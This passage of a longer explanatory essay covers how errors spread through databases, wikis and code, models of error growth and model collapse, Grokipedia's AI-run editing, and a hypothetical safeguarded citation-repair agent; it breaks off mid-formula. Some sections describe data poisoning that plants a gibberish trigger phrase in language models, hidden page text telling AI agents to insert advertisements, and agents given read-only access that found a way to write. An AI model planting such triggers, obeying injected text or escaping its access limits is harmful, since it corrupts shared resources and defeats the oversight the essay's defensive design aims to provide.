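Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people maintain. Suppose an agent introduces a bug into a package that converts addresses to map coordinates. A route-planning program uses the package, and a delivery company's app uses the route planner. The company may never have heard of the package, but its vans now go to the wrong street.

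The correction has to travel the same way. After the package's maintainer releases a fixed version, the route planner's maintainers have to adopt it and publish their own release, and then the company has to update its app. If the route planner's release and the app update each take a month, the vans keep going wrong for two months after the fix. For a program as widespread as curl, some devices may never get a given fix.

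Updates are slow partly because many projects "pin" their packages, keeping one exact version until someone changes it. Pinning delays both corrections and new errors. A project that waits a week before adopting a release may avoid a bad one that other users discover in the meantime.

Errors are easier to trace in software than in text, because a project normally lists the packages it uses. A program can follow these lists to find everything that depends on a faulty release, and the bots that propose library updates work this way. But if a programmer or an agent pastes the faulty code into another project, the copy won't appear in that project's list and the bots won't propose a fix.

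### Why a revert doesn't repair the copies

Reverting a wrong edit fixes only the copies that update automatically from the original. For example, a Wikipedia page that displays a fact directly from Wikidata will show the new value once someone corrects it there. A newspaper story, a translation or an ordinary copied entry does not update this way, so someone has to find and correct each one separately.

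Often nobody knows where a wrong edit has spread. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% contained structured information about where their annotations came from. In about a tenth of those, the source was a record that the database had since removed or merged with another. This probably underestimates how many records are out of date, because it leaves out sources that someone corrected without removing them.

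Even someone who finds a wrong copy may not be allowed to change it. GenBank is an archive, so only the people who submitted an entry can correct it. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong entries, 96% still listed the same functions, and only three had been corrected.

A spelling mistake shows how persistent copied errors can be. Someone typed "Putaitve" instead of "Putative" in a protein's description, and software copied it into other entries. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found it in 99 of them. Curators fixed many of the early ones, but in 2022 Goudey and colleagues still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records. This misspelling is harmless and easy to find with a search. A wrong function that is spelled correctly is much harder to find, because the same words are right in other entries.

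Copies of an error can also undo its correction. In 2007, an editor added a claim to Wikipedia's rabbit article that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the claim in 2010, but someone restored it in 2015, citing a source from 2011. The linguist Ben Zimmer eventually traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then the word had appeared in books, so it may no longer be an error.

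### How copying raises the error rate

A simple model shows how these errors build up. Suppose a share *c* of new entries are copied from existing entries chosen at random, and the rest are original and wrong with probability *a*. Copying a correct entry introduces an error with probability *b*.

If *x* is the share of existing entries that are wrong, a copy can be wrong because its source was wrong (probability *x*) or because the source was right and the copying went wrong (probability (1 − *x*)*b*). The chance that a new entry is wrong is therefore

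(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*[*x* + (1 − *x*)*b*].

The error rate settles when new entries are wrong exactly as often as existing ones, so that this expression equals *x*. Moving every term with *x* to one side gives *x*(1 − *c* + *cb*) = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*, and so

*x* = ((1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*) / (1 − *c* + *cb*).

Suppose 2% of original entries are wrong and copying an entry adds an error 1% of the time. The long-run error rate is then 5.8% if 80% of new entries are copies, and 17.6% if 95% are.

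Perfect copying does not raise the error rate, however much people copy. Otherwise, errors can build up in copies of copies, because each copying step can add a new one. In the long run, the average entry is four steps away from an original at 80% copying, and nineteen at 95%.

However, the error rate can take a very long time to approach its long-run level. A database that starts with 2% errors and then takes 95% of its new entries from old ones has an error rate of only 4.0% after growing tenfold, and 7.3% after growing a thousandfold. The rate rises faster if people copy mainly from recent entries, which have been through more copying.

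Now suppose people also correct errors, one entry at a time. While the database grows by 1%, they fix *r*% of its wrong entries. For every new entry, this removes *rx* wrong ones, which adds *r* to the bottom of the formula:

*x* = ((1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*) / (1 − *c* + *cb* + *r*).

| Corrections | Long-run error rate, 80% copied | Long-run error rate, 95% copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 17.6% |
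| *r* = 0.2 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| *r* = 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Corrections help most where entries are copied most, because fixing a wrong entry also prevents future copies of the error. In the GenBank sample, three of the 111 wrong entries had been corrected, which suggests that *r* was close to zero.

Checking entries as people copy them also greatly reduces errors. If curators catch and correct half of the wrong copies before adding them, the long-run error rate at 95% copying falls from 17.6% to 1.1%, even if nobody ever fixes an old entry. The rate falls this far because an error has to escape a check every time someone copies it.

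The model treats every entry as equally likely to be copied and every act of copying as equally risky, and it leaves out people who compare several sources. It can't predict Wikipedia's error rate without measurements of how much of Wikipedia is copied and how accurately.

In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues developed a probabilistic model of the same process, in which errors spread through a protein database along chains of copied functions. Their model covered copying between similar proteins, whereas the formula above ignores similarity. Schnoes and colleagues summarise such models as showing that copying can seriously degrade a database that starts with enough errors. In the simple formula, the long-run error rate would still be 16% with perfect originals and 95% copying.

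Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended the theory to databases with several levels of quality. This is closer to reality, since a hand-checked database such as Swiss-Prot can have far fewer errors than automatically annotated ones, and a single figure for *x* would hide that difference.

### What agents change

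Agents can add entries much faster than people can. In the model, *r* is the rate of correction relative to growth, so it halves if agents double the rate of growth and volunteers keep correcting errors at the same pace. At 95% copying, a fall in *r* from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the long-run error rate from 4.0% to 6.6%, even if the agents were as accurate as the people before them.

Agents can also copy an error before anyone reverts it. If editors revert a bad edit within two hours, few journalists will have used it, but an agent that read the article in that time could have copied the error to several other sites.

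Agents can also make the same mistake in many places without copying from each other. Rambot did this with the census's errors, but it was a single program. Agents with different operators may run on the same language model, and that model might misread the council's minutes in the same way each time. One agent would then put "Foundry Lane" in Wikipedia, another in OpenStreetMap and a third in the route planner. The agreement between the three would be very weak evidence that the name was right. Agreement is normally good evidence because people working separately rarely make the same mistake.

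Agents might be most useful for finding every copy of an error that someone has already identified. The volunteers 林 describes check a suspicious account's other edits by hand, and an agent could do the same for thousands of edits.

*Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) traced individual sentences from entry to entry in the protein database UniProtKB. It found patterns of copying that may indicate errors, covering more than 100,000 sentences. If curators have deleted a sentence from the entry where it first appeared, the remaining copies are worth rechecking. This method finds only copies with the same wording. A language model could also recognise the claim in a paraphrase or translation, although it would sometimes match claims that are different.

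Correcting all those copies would itself be a mass edit across several communities with different rules. It would also work only if the agent had correctly identified which version was wrong. If the council had actually chosen "Foundry Lane", an agent that replaced it everywhere with "Foundry Road" would leave no correct copy to check against.

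## What happens when models are trained on AI-edited commons?

A language model trained on Wikipedia is another derived resource. If a company copies the town's article during the three weeks when it contains the wrong name, "Foundry Lane", the company's next model may learn that name and repeat it to people who never open Wikipedia. Correcting the article afterwards doesn't change the model. An agent built on that model might write "Foundry Lane" in another article, and a later model could learn it from there.

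AI edits could harm a model in other ways besides teaching it a false fact. The model might lose variety, handling common subjects well but forgetting rare ones. Somebody might also deliberately plant text to make the model behave in a certain way. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, adding a million varied and accurate articles to the training data would not correct the street name.

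### Why a small commons has a large influence

Wikipedia is tiny compared with the rest of the web, but AI developers have given it extra weight in training because they trust it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3. English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI had collected, or 0.6%, but it made up 3% of the text used in training. OpenAI used the Wikipedia text about three times during training, but used less than half of the ordinary web pages it had collected.

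Meta also used Wikipedia to filter other web pages when it trained its first Llama model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference. Meta discarded web pages that didn't look like one. An agent that changes the references in many articles could therefore slightly change what a model learns from the rest of the web. Wikipedia itself made up 4.5% of the training data, and public code on GitHub made up another 4.5%.

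These recipes are old, and the leading companies now publish few such details. Newer models may weight Wikipedia differently. They also look things up while answering, so an error in an article can appear in the answers of a model that never trained on it. In that case, correcting the article solves the problem.

### Model collapse in its simplest form

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in successive generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. It can happen even if every model performs as well as its data allow.

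Suppose a model only has to learn how people's heights vary. Heights roughly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with an average μ and a variance σ², which measures how spread out the heights are. The model fits a curve to the heights of *n* people. It then generates *n* new heights from that curve, and the next model trains only on those.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the observed heights most probable. It uses the sample's own average, *m*, and the variance

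*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *m*)².

The sum in this formula can be rewritten as

Σ(*xᵢ* − *m*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*m* − μ)².

On average, the first term on the right is *n*σ². The sample average *m* misses μ by a squared distance of σ²/*n* on average, so the last term is σ². The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

(*n*σ² − σ²)/*n* = σ²(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The fitted curve is slightly too narrow because people in a sample are always a little closer to their own average than to the true one. The error compounds with each generation, so after *t* generations the expected variance is σ²((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*t*. With 100 people per sample and 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. With 10,000 people per sample, it would still be 99%.

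Unusually tall and short people disappear fastest. In the original population, about 1 person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average height. A curve with 37% of the original variance puts only about 1 in 1,000 that far from its own average. The average also drifts, because each model starts from the previous model's average and adds a new error. After the hundred generations, it has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

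A statistician could correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still narrows in the long run. The same thing happens to an investment that gains or loses 50% each year with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, but one good year and one bad year leave 75% of the money, so nearly every investor ends up with almost nothing while a few become very rich. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 under the corrected formula. Biased estimates speed this up, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

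Facts can disappear in a similar way. In a hypothetical dataset of a million statements, only one gives the old name of Mill Road. Each new dataset consists of a million statements drawn at random, with repeats, from the one before. The old name has a 37% chance of being missing from the first new dataset and an 84% chance of being lost by the tenth, and once lost it cannot reappear in later datasets.

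### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they then had the model write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times.

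The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a real text. Lower is better. The model's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations trained only on artificial text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, performance dropped only slightly.

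The samples they print look worse than one would expect from these numbers. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, so variety fell, as expected. But they also wrote some sentences that the first model would almost never have produced. These were new errors that each generation of models passed on to the next. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

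The experiment shows that language models can collapse within a few generations, but it is weaker evidence about the models people use now. OPT-125m was tiny even in 2024, and the researchers had it generate text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety by itself. Most importantly, in the version with the worst results, every model after the first learned only from its predecessor's output.

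### What if the original data stay?

New text on the web doesn't normally replace old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on that output plus all the earlier data. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got worse at predicting the original stories with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated.

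The researchers explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from several weighted inputs, such as a house's price from its size and age. Each generation fits the weights to a batch of data and then produces a new batch with some random noise. Let *v* be the expected squared error that the noise in one batch causes. If each batch replaces the last, every generation keeps the previous generation's error and adds a new one, so the error after *n* generations is *nv*.

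Now suppose the batches accumulate. By generation *n*, there are *n* − 1 old batches, which together give the previous model's weights. The new batch alone would give those weights plus a new error, *e*. The fit to all *n* batches is the average, so it contains only *e*/*n* of the new error. Squaring this gives a contribution of *v*/*n*², and the total is

*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

However many terms there are, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error can therefore grow by at most 64%.

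Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by replacing the data with purely artificial datasets that grew at the same rate. The language models still got worse, though more slowly, and in the linear model the error grows without limit, like the logarithm of *n*. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's, and its middle column is approximate.

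| Generation | Replaced by the same amount | Replaced by a growing amount | Added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A bounded error can still be harmful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture does worse than one trained only on the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models that generate pictures of faces. With replacement, the faces became nearly identical. With accumulation, the error grew much more slowly and men and women still looked different, but the models seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories. Such a loss may barely raise the average error because few faces in the data have these details.

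### How much harm does a small share do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, without any repeated training. They asked what happens if a fixed share of a model's data is synthetic, meaning that it follows a different pattern from the real data. For a linear model with plenty of data, they found that the error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

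where σ² is the noise in the data, *d* is the number of quantities the model must learn, *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic pattern is from the real one. More data shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. As long as *p* stays the same, the model can never get below *p*²*c*².

The researchers write that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense. That is correct, but the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is only one ten-thousandth of *c*². If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the ordinary error doesn't fall to that level until the model has 10,000 examples for each quantity it must learn. At 10%, the floor is a hundred times higher, and the ordinary error reaches it at 100 examples per quantity.

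For false facts, this formula accounts for whether edits are accurate, but not for whether a machine made them. A person's hoax about the inventor of the toaster would count towards *p*, and an agent's perfectly accurate edits would have a *c*² of zero. Because the errors are all in the same direction, collecting more articles doesn't average them out as it does with random noise. This is one reason to worry about many agents that share a model and its mistakes.

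Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits, where progress did level off. When they tested it on GPT-2, an old language model, moderate amounts of synthetic stories slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't go that far.

Tests with larger amounts of data have been more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic text didn't necessarily make a model worse, and that results depended on the kind of text. Any benefit usually came from rephrased versions of natural text mixed with the originals, whereas new textbook-style text often did harm even when most of the data was natural. An agent that only tidies up an article is doing something like rephrasing, while one that writes an article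 from memory is closer to the textbook case. English Wikipedia's guideline on AI text makes a similar distinction for other reasons.

### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. For *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows forever. Others use the term when variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases disappear, a model starts inventing things absent from the real data, or extra data stop helping as much as they used to.

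This has led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from one result. In an experiment on images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment described this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same graph showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which experiments resemble what AI companies do. Companies still have the older data when they train a new model. They also use more data each time and filter it better, although the human share of what is available is falling. Under these conditions, the researchers don't expect average error to rise catastrophically. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how quickly.

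They also calculate that in the simplest model of repeated sampling, the number of generations before all variety disappears is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by a measure of its variety. For the text on the web, that would be trillions of generations of models. This is a good argument against predictions that training on AI output will soon ruin AI, but rare facts can disappear much sooner. In the Mill Road example, a million statements would take a very long time to reduce to one, but the old street name would probably be gone within three draws.

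Schaeffer is also an author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the review is not neutral about that paper. The review's main factual point is still hard to dispute, because the most alarming results do come from experiments that throw away the real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that a collapsed model can hardly recover. But a company that has kept its older data can train a new model on it, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading companies already have such data.

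### Does filtering help?

Much of the theory published in 2026 is about choosing which synthetic data to keep. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the part of a synthetic dataset that passed a check was far better for training than the whole dataset, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written data.

A made-up example shows how much a good check can reduce errors. Suppose 10% of the statements agents write are wrong. A checker who opens the sources accepts 95% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. Of every 1,000 statements, 855 true and 20 false ones get through, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. A checker who judges only whether a statement sounds plausible might accept true and false ones equally often, which would leave the error rate at 10%.

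Wikipedia's reviewers can act as this kind of filter for AI companies, which don't pay them for it. But they keep false statements out of a model's training data only if they open the cited sources.

Automatic filters can also make the loss of variety worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes methods that score synthetic text by the probability a model assigns to it. Such a filter would tend to keep ordinary sentences and drop unusual ones, including those that contain the rare facts that collapse removes first. Other methods compare the synthetic data with the real data as a whole, or rely on a judge that can tell them apart. According to the paper, these methods assume access to a complete picture of the real data, which someone with only part of it lacks.

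Another approach is to keep synthetic and real data apart. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training on a mixture leaves an error that more data can't remove, and proves that a simple two-stage procedure avoids the problem. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists filtering by origin among the remedies. Both approaches require knowing which text a model wrote, and wikis seldom record this.

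Models can learn from each other's synthetic data without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train this way. A model that sees only another model's output can remain accurate if that other model learned from stable sources. Collapse comes from contamination by models that have no stable source, direct or indirect. By analogy, a wiki could keep the models trained on it accurate as long as its editors check it against independent sources, such as the council's minutes.

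### Does a wiki keep its data or replace them?

A wiki both keeps human text and replaces it. When an agent rewrites a paragraph, the old version stays in the page's history, which anyone can download. But companies usually train on the current text of each article, where the agent's paragraph has replaced the human one, as happened in the experiments with the worst results.

The replacement is only partial, though, and people keep writing. The linear model can be adapted to this case. Suppose that in each generation a share *h* of the text is new and written by people, while the rest comes from the previous model. Only the machine-written share passes on the old error, so the error shrinks by a factor of (1 − *h*) before the new noise is added. In the long run the expected squared error, *V*, satisfies

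*V* = (1 − *h*)²*V* + *v*, which gives *V* = *v* / (1 − (1 − *h*)²).

If people write half the text, the error settles at 1.33 times that of a model trained on human text alone. If they write 10%, it settles at 5.3 times, and if they write 1%, at about 50 times. Any steady supply of human writing keeps the error from growing endlessly, but a wiki written almost entirely by agents would still be a poor source. English Wikipedia was a long way from that in 2024, when an estimated 5% of its new articles contained AI text.

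A company could avoid the replacement problem by training on old copies of Wikipedia as well as the current one. An article saved in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, is almost certainly free of chatbot text, but it still contains the outdated "Mill Road". Training on such copies would preserve human writing but also teach the model some obsolete facts, unless the company labelled each copy with its date.

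Code projects keep their old versions too, and code has an advantage as training data because a company can run tests on it and remove some of the bad code before a model learns from it. But tests can't restore variety. If agents always solve a problem the same way, every copy may pass its tests while the alternatives gradually become rare.

### Small-language Wikipedias

The reassuring results depend on a large stock of human text, which many languages lack. Some of their Wikipedias have hardly any active editors. In September 2025, volunteers working on editions in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*.

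Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. Most articles were very short or made no sense. Some of the nonsense came from early experimental translation programs and some from newer tools such as Google Translate. One administrator, who had studied the language academically, had to find and delete it.

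On 12 September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) lists the committee's reasons, including the risk of harm to the language, an apparently negative attitude in Greenland toward the project and the lack of a community to maintain it. Any articles worth keeping were to move to the Incubator, a site where volunteers build new editions.

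For a language with so little text online, Wikipedia can be one of the main sources a model learns from. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes a possible loop in which bad translation programs fill the wiki with bad Greenlandic, companies train new models on it, and those models also translate badly. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø who has warned for years about badly run Wikipedia editions, also expects AI models for these languages to reflect what is in their Wikipedias.

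Nobody quoted in these reports measured the loop by training models with and without the bad pages. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula does suggest that the risk is much greater for Greenlandic than for English. If half the text is machine translation, the floor in the formula is a quarter of *c*², or 2,500 times as high as with 1%. Nonsensical mistranslations are also very different from real Greenlandic, so *c*² would be large. Real language models are far more complicated than this formula and can carry over some of what they have learned from other languages, so the figure shows only how quickly the problem grows with the share of bad text.

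The usual remedies are also weaker. A company can't train on older human-written articles instead if people wrote hardly any. Filtering requires someone who reads the language, and for Greenlandic Wikipedia that was one volunteer. A filter built for English might even rank machine translations above human writing, because the translations tend to follow familiar patterns.

Closing the edition stops it from collecting more nonsense, but it doesn't remove the pages from datasets that companies have already built. It also removes a place where speakers might have published something better. The committee had to weigh that loss against the fact that almost no speakers had done so in two decades.

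### Text planted on purpose

In data poisoning, unlike in the examples so far, somebody tries to make a model behave in a certain way by putting text where a company will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues warned in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an outsider could do this cheaply to several widely used datasets, including ones built from Wikipedia. They told the datasets' maintainers before publishing, and proposed defences.

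A small number of bad pages can affect a model even when they are a tiny fraction of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, with up to 13 billion parameters, from scratch on data that included documents designed to make them write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough for every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

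A planted behaviour seems to depend on the number of documents that contain it, whereas in the formula for accidental errors the harm depends on the synthetic share and so shrinks as a company adds good data. One explanation for the difference is that the planted phrase appears nowhere else, so nothing in the ordinary text contradicts it, while a false street name is contradicted by every page that gives the right one.

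The experiment means that a company can't assume a dataset is safe just because nearly all of it is good. But it tested a harmless behaviour in models that were small by today's standards. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model do something complicated, or that the effect would survive the further training companies give their models before release.

A poisoned model may still produce varied and accurate text, so tests for model collapse or false statements could miss the problem. A commons offers some protection because reviewers revert many suspicious edits, and a company benefits from training on versions that reviewers have had time to check. If reviewers later discover that an account was planting text, a company that recorded which version of each page it used can check whether any of that text was in its training data.

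## What would an acceptable editing agent look like?

An operator can give an agent more or less freedom. If a street name in a Wikipedia article looks out of date, the agent could report it, draft a correction for a person to save, or change the name by itself. The table compares four arrangements by who decides and the consequences of a mistake.

| What the agent may do | Who decides on each edit | What a mistake costs |
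|---|---|---|
| Flag a problem | A person, who also writes the edit | A few minutes of a volunteer's time |
| Suggest an edit | A person, who accepts or rejects it | The same few minutes, or a wrong edit if the person doesn't check |
| Edit within one approved task | The agent, within limits set by the community | Wrong edits of one known kind, until somebody stops it |
| Edit freely | The agent | Wrong edits of any kind, anywhere |

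### Flags, suggestions and approved tasks

Wikipedia has used machine learning to flag edits for years. A service called ORES, launched in late 2015, estimated how likely each new edit was to be damaging, so volunteers could look at the most suspicious ones first. If ORES wrongly flagged a harmless edit, a volunteer read it and moved on.

Rapid, an OpenStreetMap editor developed by Meta, is a good example of software that suggests edits. It shows mappers where a neural network has detected roads in satellite images. A road joins the map only if a mapper selects it, compares it with the image and saves it. The network may mistake a dry riverbed for a road, but a person can often see the difference. The image doesn't show the road's name, so adding that still takes local knowledge. Maintainers of open-source projects also decide whether to merge the security patches that Trail of Bits sends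 them.

A suggestion is safer than a direct edit only if somebody checks it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers looked less closely as AI-written code increased. A mapper who accepts 500 AI-detected roads in an hour is in effect doing a bulk import that nobody has discussed.

The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy, published in April 2025, proposed using AI to support human editors, who would still decide what articles say. AI would translate common topics, guide newcomers, help editors find information, and do tedious work for the volunteers who check edits. The strategy prioritised help with checking over generating new text, because editors can check only a limited amount. A dispute over machine-written summaries still arose two months later.

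Many Wikipedia bots edit without a person approving each change, but only on tasks the community has approved. InternetArchiveBot, for example, finds dead links and adds links to saved copies of the pages. The bot that LLVM's council approved to maintain build files is a rarer case because it uses a language model.

### Grokipedia, where an AI decides

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. Grokipedia shows how an encyclopedia works when an AI system has the final say, though it isn't a knowledge commons in the full sense, because no community sets its rules and readers can't revert an edit.

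Grokipedia launched with 885,279 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it collected were derived from Wikipedia and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Wikipedia's open licence allows this reuse. Later versions appear to rely less on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025).

The Grokipedia articles that didn't carry Wikipedia's licence had worse sources. They were 3.2 times as likely as the same articles on Wikipedia to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one. This is partly because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite twice as many sources, which gives them more chances to include a bad one. But unreliable sources also made up a larger share of Grokipedia's citations. The ratings come from Wikipedia's editors, whose judgment Grokipedia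 was meant to challenge, but few people would defend Grokipedia's 42 citations of the Nazi website Stormfront.

The evidence on Grokipedia's accuracy comes from checks of particular articles. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material was unsupported by its citations, had no references, or was misleading or opinionated. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta writes that her original Grokipedia entry falsely accused her team of censoring 22 million tweets.

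In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) checked Grokipedia's two articles about himself. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name. The other, about his career in journalism, ran to 5,600 words and contained 32 errors, or one every 175 words. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him contained none. Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the 32 erroneous details from nothing. Adair founded PolitiFact and knows his own life, so he probably noticed errors that an ordinary reader would miss. He also thought Grok was good at finding obscure details, and that Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that.

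CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which found that Grok had come to make more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, as well as deciding which to accept. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The similar rates suggest that Grok didn't favour its own ideas, but they don't show that it judged them well. A model that misreads a source when it suggests an edit may misread it again when it reviews the edit.

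Errors can also be hard to remove. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes an attempt to delete an event that the AI had made up. The request failed partly because it lacked support from several independent sources, but no source is likely to report that an imaginary event didn't happen. Wikipedia avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a statement.

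In late April, Grokipedia stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after that. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public in June. Before the freeze, Grok approved 76.5% of factual corrections, and the median decision took about three minutes.

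DiResta and Robertson also found that the public record of past decisions was unreliable. After what looked like a mass rewrite in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected. On the actress Prunella Scales's page, nine of the ten edits that Grok had approved in launch week were now marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

Grok began processing suggestions and rechecking some articles again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, Adair still found many articles out of date. xAI's reasons for the pause are unknown. Readers kept sending in corrections during the five-month pause but could not apply them themselves.

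### An agent that repairs dead citations

A citation goes dead when the web page it links to disappears. InternetArchiveBot can handle the simple cases, but sometimes the page has moved, or the saved copy shows only an error message or a later version without the relevant passage. A language model could help with these. The hypothetical design below is meant to limit the damage if the model behaves badly.

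The operator would first ask for approval, as for any bot. The request would name the model, its tools and the one change it will make, which is to replace a dead link with a working copy of the same document. The agent would not look for a different source, because it might choose a real one on the right subject that doesn't support the statement. That was the most common problem in the AI-written articles that Wiki Education checked. If the agent found no copy, it would add the citation to a list for people to check.

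Until the community approves the task, the agent would only be able to read. The operator should have a separate program fetch pages for the agent and block all its other connections. The agent could read Wikipedia's articles from a downloaded copy, which would also reduce the load on the foundation's servers. Telling the agent not to edit would be a weak safeguard, because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia without an account. Web access that seems to be read-only might not be enough either, since the DseWiki agents had that and found a way to write.

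The agent would output a list of proposed repairs, each with the old link, the new link and the passage that supports the statement in the article. Because the agent would choose its edits before making any of them, volunteers could inspect any edit before the first one goes live. This would solve much of the problem that an operator can't describe an agent's edits in advance.

After approval, a simple program without a language model would use a labelled account to save the listed edits. It would reject any change outside the citation, and any new link that doesn't lead to the original publisher or a recognised archive. If a page the agent reads contains hidden text telling AI systems to insert an advertisement, the agent might obey, but the program wouldn't save the advertisement. Each edit summary would link to the edit's entry on the list, so readers could see the evidence.

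The program would save 50 edits on the first day, then wait while people checked them. At the twenty edits a minute that Wikipedia's bots customarily keep to, a fault could reach 28,800 articles in a day. At 50 edits a day, a job of 100,000 edits would take more than five years. But if the batch size doubled after each good batch, up to 2,000 edits a day, the job would take about eight weeks. Anyone could ask for a whole batch to be reverted, which would usually be easy because replacing a link rarely gets in the way of later edits.

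The community would also be able to stop the agent. Any established editor could change a control page from "run" to "stop". The program would check this page before each edit and halt if it was set to "stop" or couldn't be loaded. The agent would have no access to the page. Administrators could also block the account.

Finally, the operator would be a named person, or at least someone with a long-standing account, who answers questions personally. If the operator didn't reply within a week, the agent would stop.

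### How much does a trial prove?

Suppose volunteers check 300 randomly chosen repairs from the list and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random edits are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect trial 5% of the time is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

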